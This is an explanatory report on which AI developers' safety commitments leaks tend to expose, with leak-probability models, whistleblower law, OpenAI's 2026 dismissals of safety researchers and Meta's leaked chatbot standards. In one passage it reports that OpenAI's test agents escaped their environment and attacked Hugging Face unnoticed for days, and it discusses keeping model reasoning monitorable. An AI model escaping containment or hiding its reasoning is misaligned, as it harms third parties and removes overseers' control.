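# Which AI safety commitments leaks expose and which they rarely reach

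## What AI developers promise and what a leak can check

Companies that build advanced AI systems publicly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard the models against theft and let staff speak openly about risks. A commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct on safety. It may appear in a company policy, a voluntary pledge to a government, or a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies at set thresholds.

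Outsiders can check few of these commitments. Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that people outside a company are "often ill-equipped to assess" whether its actions match its stated principles. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine, and they recommended audits, bounties for finding faults and sharing information about incidents. None of their ten recommendations concerned leaks, which have since become one of the unplanned ways the public learns what a developer does.

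How much a leak can show depends on the promise. When Meta's internal rules for its chatbots reached the press in 2025, any reader could compare them with the company's public assurances. A promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is harder to check. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Protecting them takes access controls, logging and staff vetting for as long as the weights exist, and no single document could show that a company had kept all of that up.

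### What counts as a leak

A leak is non-public company information that becomes public without the company's authorisation, whether deliberately or by accident. For example, an employee might pass a memo to a reporter, or a web team might leave a draft page open to search engines.

Unlike a leak, a report to a regulator goes to an authority that may keep it confidential. A named former employee stakes their reputation on a claim, often without any document to support it. Court disclosure is legally compelled, and a judge can decide how much of the material the public sees. A company authorises its own announcements and chooses what goes into them. Anthropic, for example, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met a goal for attacking its own safeguards ahead of a January 2027 target, having both set the goal and judged the result itself.

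Many cases combine leaked material with authorised statements. By October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had publicly defended it in a long reply to a critic, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger thezvi.

### Six kinds of commitment

Two sets of voluntary pledges contain much of the wording that developers have since repeated. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a list of eight from 2023, apply only to models more powerful than the signing company's current best. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the second set, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy), which includes a promise to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a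 comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve developers had published one by December 2025. The promises in all these texts fall into six kinds.

Content rules govern what a chatbot may produce. Their public wording tends to be broad, and the detail is in internal guidelines. In the White House list, for example, companies commit "generally" to "protecting children", in the same sentence as privacy and safety research. Broad wording gives a company only limited protection, because a guideline that plainly allowed harm to children would conflict with even the vaguest promise to protect them.

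Employment and speech terms decide what staff may say about their employer. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is unusually specific about these terms. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could "impede or discourage" current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from disclosing that the clause exists.

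Some commitments cover a developer's contracts and its spending on safety. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promise "sufficient resources" to carry out their frameworks. Anthropic has a designated officer review major contracts for consistency with its policy. Neither promise contains a figure, so a leaked budget would leave plenty of room for argument about whether it was kept. A pledge of a stated sum or share of computing power would be much easier to check.

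Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover the security of model weights. The White House commitments are relatively concrete and include "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", a programme to detect insider threats, and storage in a suitably secure environment.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluations discussed here mainly test for dangerous capabilities and for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under the White House list, companies agreed to publish a report on each significant new public model, including "the safety evaluations conducted", though they may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The Seoul signatories went further on timing, agreeing to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before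 and during training".

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before release or without any release. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting apply to public releases, so they hardly cover models that only employees use. Later frameworks do cover them. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* that Amodei had announced Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post, he recommended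 a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Promises about internal deployment are also the hardest to identify precisely. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that strong cyber capabilities would "probably" trigger safeguards for large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Some developers also now keep two frameworks. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Anthropic handles such legal duties in a separate document. AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin, as relayed by thezvi, has alleged that this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European Union's code of practice, in addition to its older voluntary framework. Anyone who wants to show that a leaked fact reveals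 a broken promise first has to establish which document contained the promise.

The signatories agreed at Seoul to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Details of how they secure model weights fit both exceptions, as do many results on dangerous capabilities, so signatories can withhold this information without breaking their promise of openness.

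### Rules, decisions and practice

A leak can show a rule, a decision or a practice. A rule is what a document sets out, a decision is what someone chose in a particular case, and a practice is what people in the company actually do over time.

An episode at Anthropic shows the difference between a rule, a decision and a practice. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had a rule that the company repeat its evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic decided to accept a three-day delay to one round, which it said gave its teams time to refine their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its practice is how punctually and thoroughly it tests its models round after round, and one late round is little evidence of that. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step before answering,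 which probably matters more than the delay. Anthropic itself disclosed both lapses in October 2024, and judged that they posed minimal risk.

If an email about the three days had leaked instead, it would have proved a breach of the letter of the policy. It would not have shown whether lateness was usual or revealed the weak techniques.

A safety framework is mostly a promise to keep doing certain things, such as limiting access, monitoring, and testing again after each advance. Anthropic, for example, promises to "keep our future practices in line" with the safeguards it describes in its risk reports, or else to track and report the deviations. The main rules of a framework are already public, so a leak can add little about them. Checking whether a developer's practices match its promises takes records from many teams over many months.

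By contrast, a leaked employment contract can come close to proving that a company broke a promise, because including a clause it promised not to impose is itself the breach. A leaked chatbot rulebook is nearly as strong as evidence, provided it is authentic and was in force. It shows what the company authorised, but not how often the chatbot did what the rules allowed.

### Pledges that have since weakened

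The promises have also changed, mostly by becoming weaker. At Seoul the signatories promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers, reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The same four companies had dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a good reason to treat the grades with care, but it matters less for the pause pledges, because the companies published the wording and anyone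 can compare the versions.

Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite contained a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It describes the goals on its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

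Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. It will hold back a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its own risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet made an equally strong case. A leaked memo showing that the company went ahead with a risky model would once have been strong evidence of a broken promise, but one would now also need to know what the company believed about its competitors at the time.

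Smaller revisions have touched the other promises that are hard to see from outside:

- On weight security, Anthropic amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.
- On evaluations, it answered the three-day overrun of 2024 by extending the interval from three months to six.
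- On internal deployment, the 30-day duty in the version of April 2026 covered significant new risks under any of the company's capability thresholds, chemical and biological weapons included. In the version of July 2026 it covers only misalignment and automated AI research.

The July version also changed who sees the full risk reports inside the company. Anthropic had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, so fewer people are guaranteed to have the material an outsider would need.

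Because of revisions like these, a leaked fact has to be checked against the version in force at the time. A four-month gap between evaluations would have broken Anthropic's policy in early 2024 but complied with it a year later. OpenAI was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

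### The claim under test

The known cases suggest that leaks often expose content rules, employment terms, and contracts or resource pledges, but rarely show how well a developer secures its model weights, what its evaluations found, or what it does with unreleased models.

Detection probability is the chance that a broken commitment becomes public through a given channel within a given time. The claim is that leaks are much more likely to expose a bad contract or a bad chatbot rule than a lapse in security or testing. If so, the public record has a coverage bias, which is a distortion caused by differences in detection probability between kinds of commitment and between companies. A developer could then look worst in some areas only because its failures there are easiest to detect, and a lack of reports about the security of its model weights would be weaker evidence of good conduct than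 a lack of reports about its contracts.

This is still a hypothesis. There appears to be no census of leaks from AI developers, so nobody knows what share concerned each kind of commitment, and the cases people remember are the ones reporters chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute offers some indirect support. Its researchers could not assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and they credited investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not made public. But they were describing disclosure in general and did not count leaks. Even a handful of leaked accounts of stolen weights, withheld test results or unannounced internal use within a single year would weaken the hypothesis considerably.

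## How internal material becomes public, and what stops it

For a deliberate leak to become public, a record has to exist, and someone who holds it must want to pass it on and accept the risk. A reporter then has to understand the material and confirm that it is genuine, and an editor has to think it newsworthy. The company usually confirms or denies it. The process of leaking tends to stop at different steps for the six kinds of commitment. If leaks do expose some kinds more than others, that difference is the most likely reason.

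Accidental leaks happen without anyone deciding to disclose something, so they don't depend on a source's motives or the risks a source would face. But they expose whatever is in publishing systems, which is more likely to be a product announcement than a log of who copied a model's weights.

### Records and the people who hold them

Chatbot rules have to be written down because the people who train and grade a model need instructions to follow, and employment terms and commercial contracts are written down because the parties sign them. Resource pledges are a little harder to check. A company's accounts show what it spent on computing, but someone may have to add up figures from several teams to learn what share went to safety.

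Most weight security failures probably never leak because nobody writes them down. If a manager forgets to remove a former colleague's access to the weights, nobody writes a memo about it. The server logs may contain a trace, but only someone who already suspects a problem would look for it. Evaluations produce results that someone can copy, but there may be no record if a test was skipped.

When a company deploys AI internally, it may not know what has happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier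 signs. If OpenAI's account is right, no employee could have leaked the attack during those days.

Once a record exists, its chance of leaking depends heavily on how many people hold it. In a simple model, n people hold the record, and each independently leaks it in a given year with probability p. The probability that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

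In an invented example, 5,000 people hold a document and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a year, so the chance of a leak that year is about 92%. If only 30 people hold it, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Even if each of the 30 is ten times as likely to leak, perhaps because they understand the danger better, it rises only to 14%. To reach 92%, each of the 30 would need a yearly chance of about 8%, which is 160 times the original 0.05%.

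Employment terms come closest to the first case, because every employee receives them and people who leave can keep their copies. Chatbot rules go to engineers, lawyers, policy staff and often outside contractors. Far fewer people see commercial contracts and budgets, although the other party to a contract also has a copy. The number of people who see evaluation results varies. Anthropic has promised to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, which would give a yearly leak chance of about 10% at the same invented p of 0.0005.

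Leaks are least likely to reveal how a company handles weight security and internal deployment, because few people know the details. Most of the workforce may know that an unreleased model is in use, while only a small team knows which safeguards it runs under. Companies also restrict some information because they expect leaks. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, it excluded the internal designs of its models (their architectures), citing a high risk of leaking.

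The model assumes that people decide independently, but they don't always do so. For example, a scandal or a round of dismissals can push many employees towards speaking at once. Suppose nobody leaks anything in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year each person's chance of leaking is 0.5%. Each person's average chance is still 0.05% a year, but in a year picked at random, the chance that the document with 5,000 readers leaks falls from 92% to 10%. The chance for the document with 30 readers barely changes, at 1.4%. Clustering therefore greatly reduces how much a large readership raises the chance of a leak in a given year, though in a bad year the widely read document is almost certain to come out.

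Employees of AI companies seem to act in groups. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. Both were public acts rather than leaks, but the pressures behind them probably also affect private decisions.

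Someone who expects a colleague to come forward may wait, so each person may become less likely to leak as more people see the material. But a leaker is also harder to identify in a larger group, since a document read by 5,000 people leaves many more suspects than one read by 30. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger at an AI company.

### Motive and risk

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of who exposes wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. "Large" meant more than $750 million in assets, according to Business Ethics (2010).

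No single type of actor exposed more than a fifth of the fraud cases. In the 2007 working-paper version of their study, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. Actors with an explicit mandate to look for fraud found only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting reform of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

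Employees had little to gain from coming forward and often seemed to lose by it. The exception was fraud against the government, where American law lets a person who brings evidence share in the money recovered. These rewards increased detection without producing more frivolous suits. Someone who reports a broken AI safety pledge normally can't get such a reward unless the breach also defrauded the government or investors.

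These percentages cover only frauds that came to light, so they cannot show how likely a fraud was to be exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate relies on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and uncovered frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Because the study was designed to find a lower bound on the undetected share, the true detection rate could be lower still.

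The figure does not apply directly to AI companies. Fraud leaves financial records and breaks well-known laws, and companies must pay auditors to look for it. AI safety lapses are harder to detect in these ways, although some AI employees, unlike most accountants, believe that lives depend on their work. The figure is still relevant because it shows that much serious misconduct can stay hidden even in a system built to find it.

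Motives for leaking also differ between the six kinds of commitment. An unfair employment clause harms the employee bound by it, and a chatbot rule that permits harm to children can shock anyone who reads it. But publishing a security weakness might help a thief, so the employees most worried about stolen weights have a good reason to complain internally and keep quiet in public. Evaluation results on biological weapons raise the same difficulty.

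The risk of being identified prevents further leaks. Evaluation staff, security engineers and the teams running unreleased models work in small groups, and a company can check who opened a file. Someone who leaks a contract that every employee has is much harder to find.

### Reporters, editors and the company's reply

A reporter can read a contract or a chatbot rulebook without special training, and can check it by asking a second employee for the same document. Test results and security logs take expert help to understand, and a reporter may find nobody outside the company who can verify them. When the technology site The Information reported in September 2026 on the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, the company's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and few readers could judge who was right.

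This step lowers the odds in the model again. If reporters can turn only one in five technical leaks into a story, the 14% chance for the group of 30 falls to about 3%. The step affects evaluation results most, because many get through the earlier steps but then need a reader who knows what a good test looks like.

Editors tend to drop stories about resource pledges and minor testing lapses. Readers immediately understand what is wrong with a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child, but they need several paragraphs of explanation to see why a missed evaluation deadline or a budget shortfall matters. News value can change quickly, though. After the attack on Hugging Face, national news organisations covered disputes about how AI models record their reasoning, a subject that would have interested very few general readers a year earlier.

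A company can hardly deny a contract when hundreds of former employees have copies, but it can more easily dismiss a fragment of test data as out of context and refuse to publish the rest. Even a subpoena may not force full disclosure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta's account is even roughly right, a reporter asking about security or internal deployment has little chance of a full answer.

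### What the law protects

Whistleblower law mainly protects people who report to an authority or to someone senior inside the company. California's general statute, for instance, protects employees who give a government agency or a superior information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of law. It does not list journalists among the recipients.

California's SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel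 and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk (Fortune, 2025). The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, so the law protects reports on some of the subjects that leaks seem to reach least. But those reports go to officials and are exempt from California's public-records law, so an employee could use the law as intended and the public might still hear nothing.

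European law goes further. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act, covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority and no adequate action followed within the set period, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. Someone working in San Francisco for an American developer would probably struggle to rely on the directive.

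The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened, identified a gap in whistleblower laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct. Conduct can violate a company's own safety policy and create serious risks without breaking any law, and these laws may not protect an employee who is fired for reporting it.

SB 53 closes part of this gap by making published frameworks binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken such commitments when it launched a new coding model (Fortune, 2026). But SB 53 may not cover promises that appear only in a separate voluntary policy, or most promises about chatbot content or research budgets, though other laws might.

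A misleading public statement can also turn a broken policy into a legal matter. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, alleging that the company had broken its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models safely. His office also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That gives OpenAI staff another official channel for information they might otherwise have given to a reporter.

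Legal protection is also slow. The engineer Devin Kim alleges in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. He sued the following June, and his allegations, which remain unproven, became public under his own name about nine months after he lost his job.

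### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three wanted to preserve monitorability, the extent to which people can see what a model is doing and why by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead a programme on how to argue that a model is safe.

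*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, is the fullest account of what happened. Within weeks of The Information's article about Astra, an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him.

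The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Each of them had worked with outsiders to some degree, and two had dealt directly with Greenblatt on matters OpenAI knew about. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak says the two of them communicated through Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he first removed company secrets from the text.

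The three researchers describe different reasons for their dismissal. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

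OpenAI first said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The company's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

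In the letter, the researchers deny being the source for The Information and say they do not know who was. They add that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that people cannot monitor. That is plausible, since safety staff need rival companies to trust them with secrets if they are to cooperate, but someone who had leaked the material might say the same thing. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

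OpenAI's public statements concern the handling of sensitive information and do not accuse the three of supplying that article. They could refer to a disclosure to Greenblatt that never reached a reporter. Sharing a secret with an outside researcher counts as a leak here only if the information then reaches the public. So even proof that the three broke company policy would not show where the leak came from.

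The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation. For example, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages were a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Such messages also hamper any leak inquiry, because they destroy evidence that could clear or incriminate someone.

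Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account. She says the company gave her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to revoke it when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The spokeswoman said OpenAI did not object to the access itself, but the company has not said publicly what it did object to.

OpenAI could have legitimate reasons for saying so little. Explaining a breach of confidentiality might repeat the breach, and employment law makes companies cautious. But a company that had punished staff for their views would also give a vague explanation, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. The public evidence does not show which happened.

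In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks without making clear what they had disclosed, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the stated reason was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. The blogger thezvi suggests that his case may partly explain why OpenAI was vague in 2026, because Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act he was fired for, and the explanation made the company look worse.

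On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

OpenAI has continued some work with outsiders. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR or to back away from its promise of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood.

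### The possible effect on later leaks

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whatever the truth about the dismissals. If OpenAI's rules were unclear, employees cannot know which conversations are safe. The researchers asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but its 9 October statement contained no such rules.

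The dismissals could worsen the existing coverage bias, because any chilling effect would probably be uneven. Safety researchers hold much of the information about evaluations and unreleased models, and they have professional reasons to talk to outsiders. Staff who hold only a contract or a chatbot rulebook have less reason to identify with the three people who were dismissed. Even if everyone became equally less willing to leak, the chance of a leak would fall proportionally more in small groups. If each person's chance of leaking halved, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 14% to 7% for the hypothetical group of 30, but only from 92% to 71% for the group of 5,000.

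The dismissals could also lead to more leaks. Employees who stop trusting internal channels may decide that a reporter is safer, and public anger at a dismissal can give them a new motive to leak. News of the dismissals leaked, and the three say they were not the source. At least some people at OpenAI were evidently still willing to talk to the press just after the leak inquiry, though personnel news is far less sensitive than a model's design.

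A fall in the number of leaks would be weak evidence on its own, because leaks about safety practice are rare. If OpenAI normally had three leaks a year, at random times, a quarter with none would still happen about 47% of the time, and a whole year with none about 5% of the time. The amount of material worth leaking also changes, since a company that has paused work on its most capable models may have less to expose.

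A chilling effect would be the natural explanation if stories about OpenAI's testing and internal models became rarer, while similar stories about Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued and OpenAI's contracts and chatbot rules still leaked as often. A shift from current to former employees as sources would also suggest one, as would a drop in how often OpenAI's safety staff consult outside researchers, which organisations such as METR could observe directly.

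From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish yearly, anonymised figures on the reports that protected employees make. These figures could help show whether employees are taking concerns to officials instead of the press. If reports rise while press leaks fall, they probably are. If both fall, fear becomes a more likely explanation, though safer conduct would also reduce both.

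## Leaked rules for what chatbots may say

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published passages from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The standards set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. In such training, people typically mark a chatbot's draft answers as acceptable or not, and the developer uses their judgements to adjust the model. The rules therefore influence a chatbot's answers but don't determine any particular one.

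The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example let a bot admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. However, the standards prohibited bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They thus gave detailed rules for talking to children under 13, whom Meta bars from its platforms, though some get in with false birth dates, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) points out.

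Meta's standards also banned hate speech, but an exception let the chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The chatbot could also invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it labelled the story untrue. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that producing such material is different from letting a user post it. If she is right, a chatbot rule comes closer than an ordinary moderation policy to describing what the company itself does.

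Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the updated document, so outsiders cannot check what the new version contains.

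### What the document proved

The leak proved that the rule existed, because Meta accepted that the text was authentic. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. But they could have approved 200 pages without reading every example, which would fit Meta's explanation that the passages were a mistake. Still, a simple slip seems unlikely, because whoever wrote the limit for under-13s had evidently thought about where to draw the line. Reuters did not report when the passages were added to the standards, and it is unclear how long they applied.

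The leak also did not show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way with children. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that they would flirt or engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, but it did not establish how common this was. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

The leak helped explain the behaviour. Outsiders could not tell from conversations alone whether Meta had allowed romantic role-play with minors or had forbidden it and failed to prevent it. The leaked standards showed that Meta's guidance allowed at least some of it.

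Some of the decisions behind the chatbots came out in January 2026, when a filing in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta became public. It included internal messages that the state's attorney general had obtained through legal discovery. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes the messages. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them. In March, two employees discussed how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots.

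These messages don't fully support Newsmax's headline. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited, and one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". The messages are good evidence that safety staff objected to parts of the plan, but they give only a second-hand account of what Zuckerberg wanted. The leak five months earlier had exposed the rule but none of these arguments.

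### What followed at Meta

On 8 September 2025, Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the standards, and asked how examples got into the document, who approved them, and whether the people who test Meta's chatbots for faults used it. Answers would have shown much more about Meta's practice than the leaked text. Markey had first urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots in 2023, so the leak strengthened an existing campaign.

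Meta soon promised that its chatbots would avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In October, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block their teenagers' chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. They added that Meta's AI should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for 13-year-olds. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told reporters that Meta's announcements that week were partly about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" (Fortune, 2025).

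On 23 January 2026, three days before the New Mexico filing became public, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. By April, Meta had begun letting parents in five countries see the topics of their teenagers' AI chats, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

Reuters' questions clearly led to the first change, the removal of the passages. The leak's role in the later changes is much less clear, because Meta was also facing lawsuits, possible legislation and earlier press reports about its chatbots. Meta attributed the January pause to work on the new characters.

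The leak probably contributed little to the largest legal outcome. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta agreed on 26 August 2026 to pay attorneys general from 52 states and other American jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion. Their claims mainly concerned the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram and the collection of children's data. Meta denied the allegations, and about $5 billion depends on whether its competitors accept similar terms.

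The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents to check whether the company carries out the agreed changes. This is far more than any leaked rulebook offers. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could learn less from the auditor than they did from one leaked document. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute raised the confidentiality problem with Bansal and Hendrix.

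Attorneys general have since turned to chatbots. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that Phil Weiser of Colorado said on the day of the settlement that chatbots posed "a comparable concern". Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, with many allegations similar to those made earlier against Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings.

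### Why contractors' instructions are easy to obtain

Meta's standards applied to contractors as well as employees. Developers often hire outside workers to write sample conversations and grade a chatbot's answers, so more people could leak a copy of the rules.

Contractors also have less reason to protect the text. Many work for a supplier, stay for a single project and own no shares in the developer. The supplier keeps its own copies, which the developer's access controls may not cover. If the supplier shares instructions through an online folder, one wrong setting can open them to anyone with the link.

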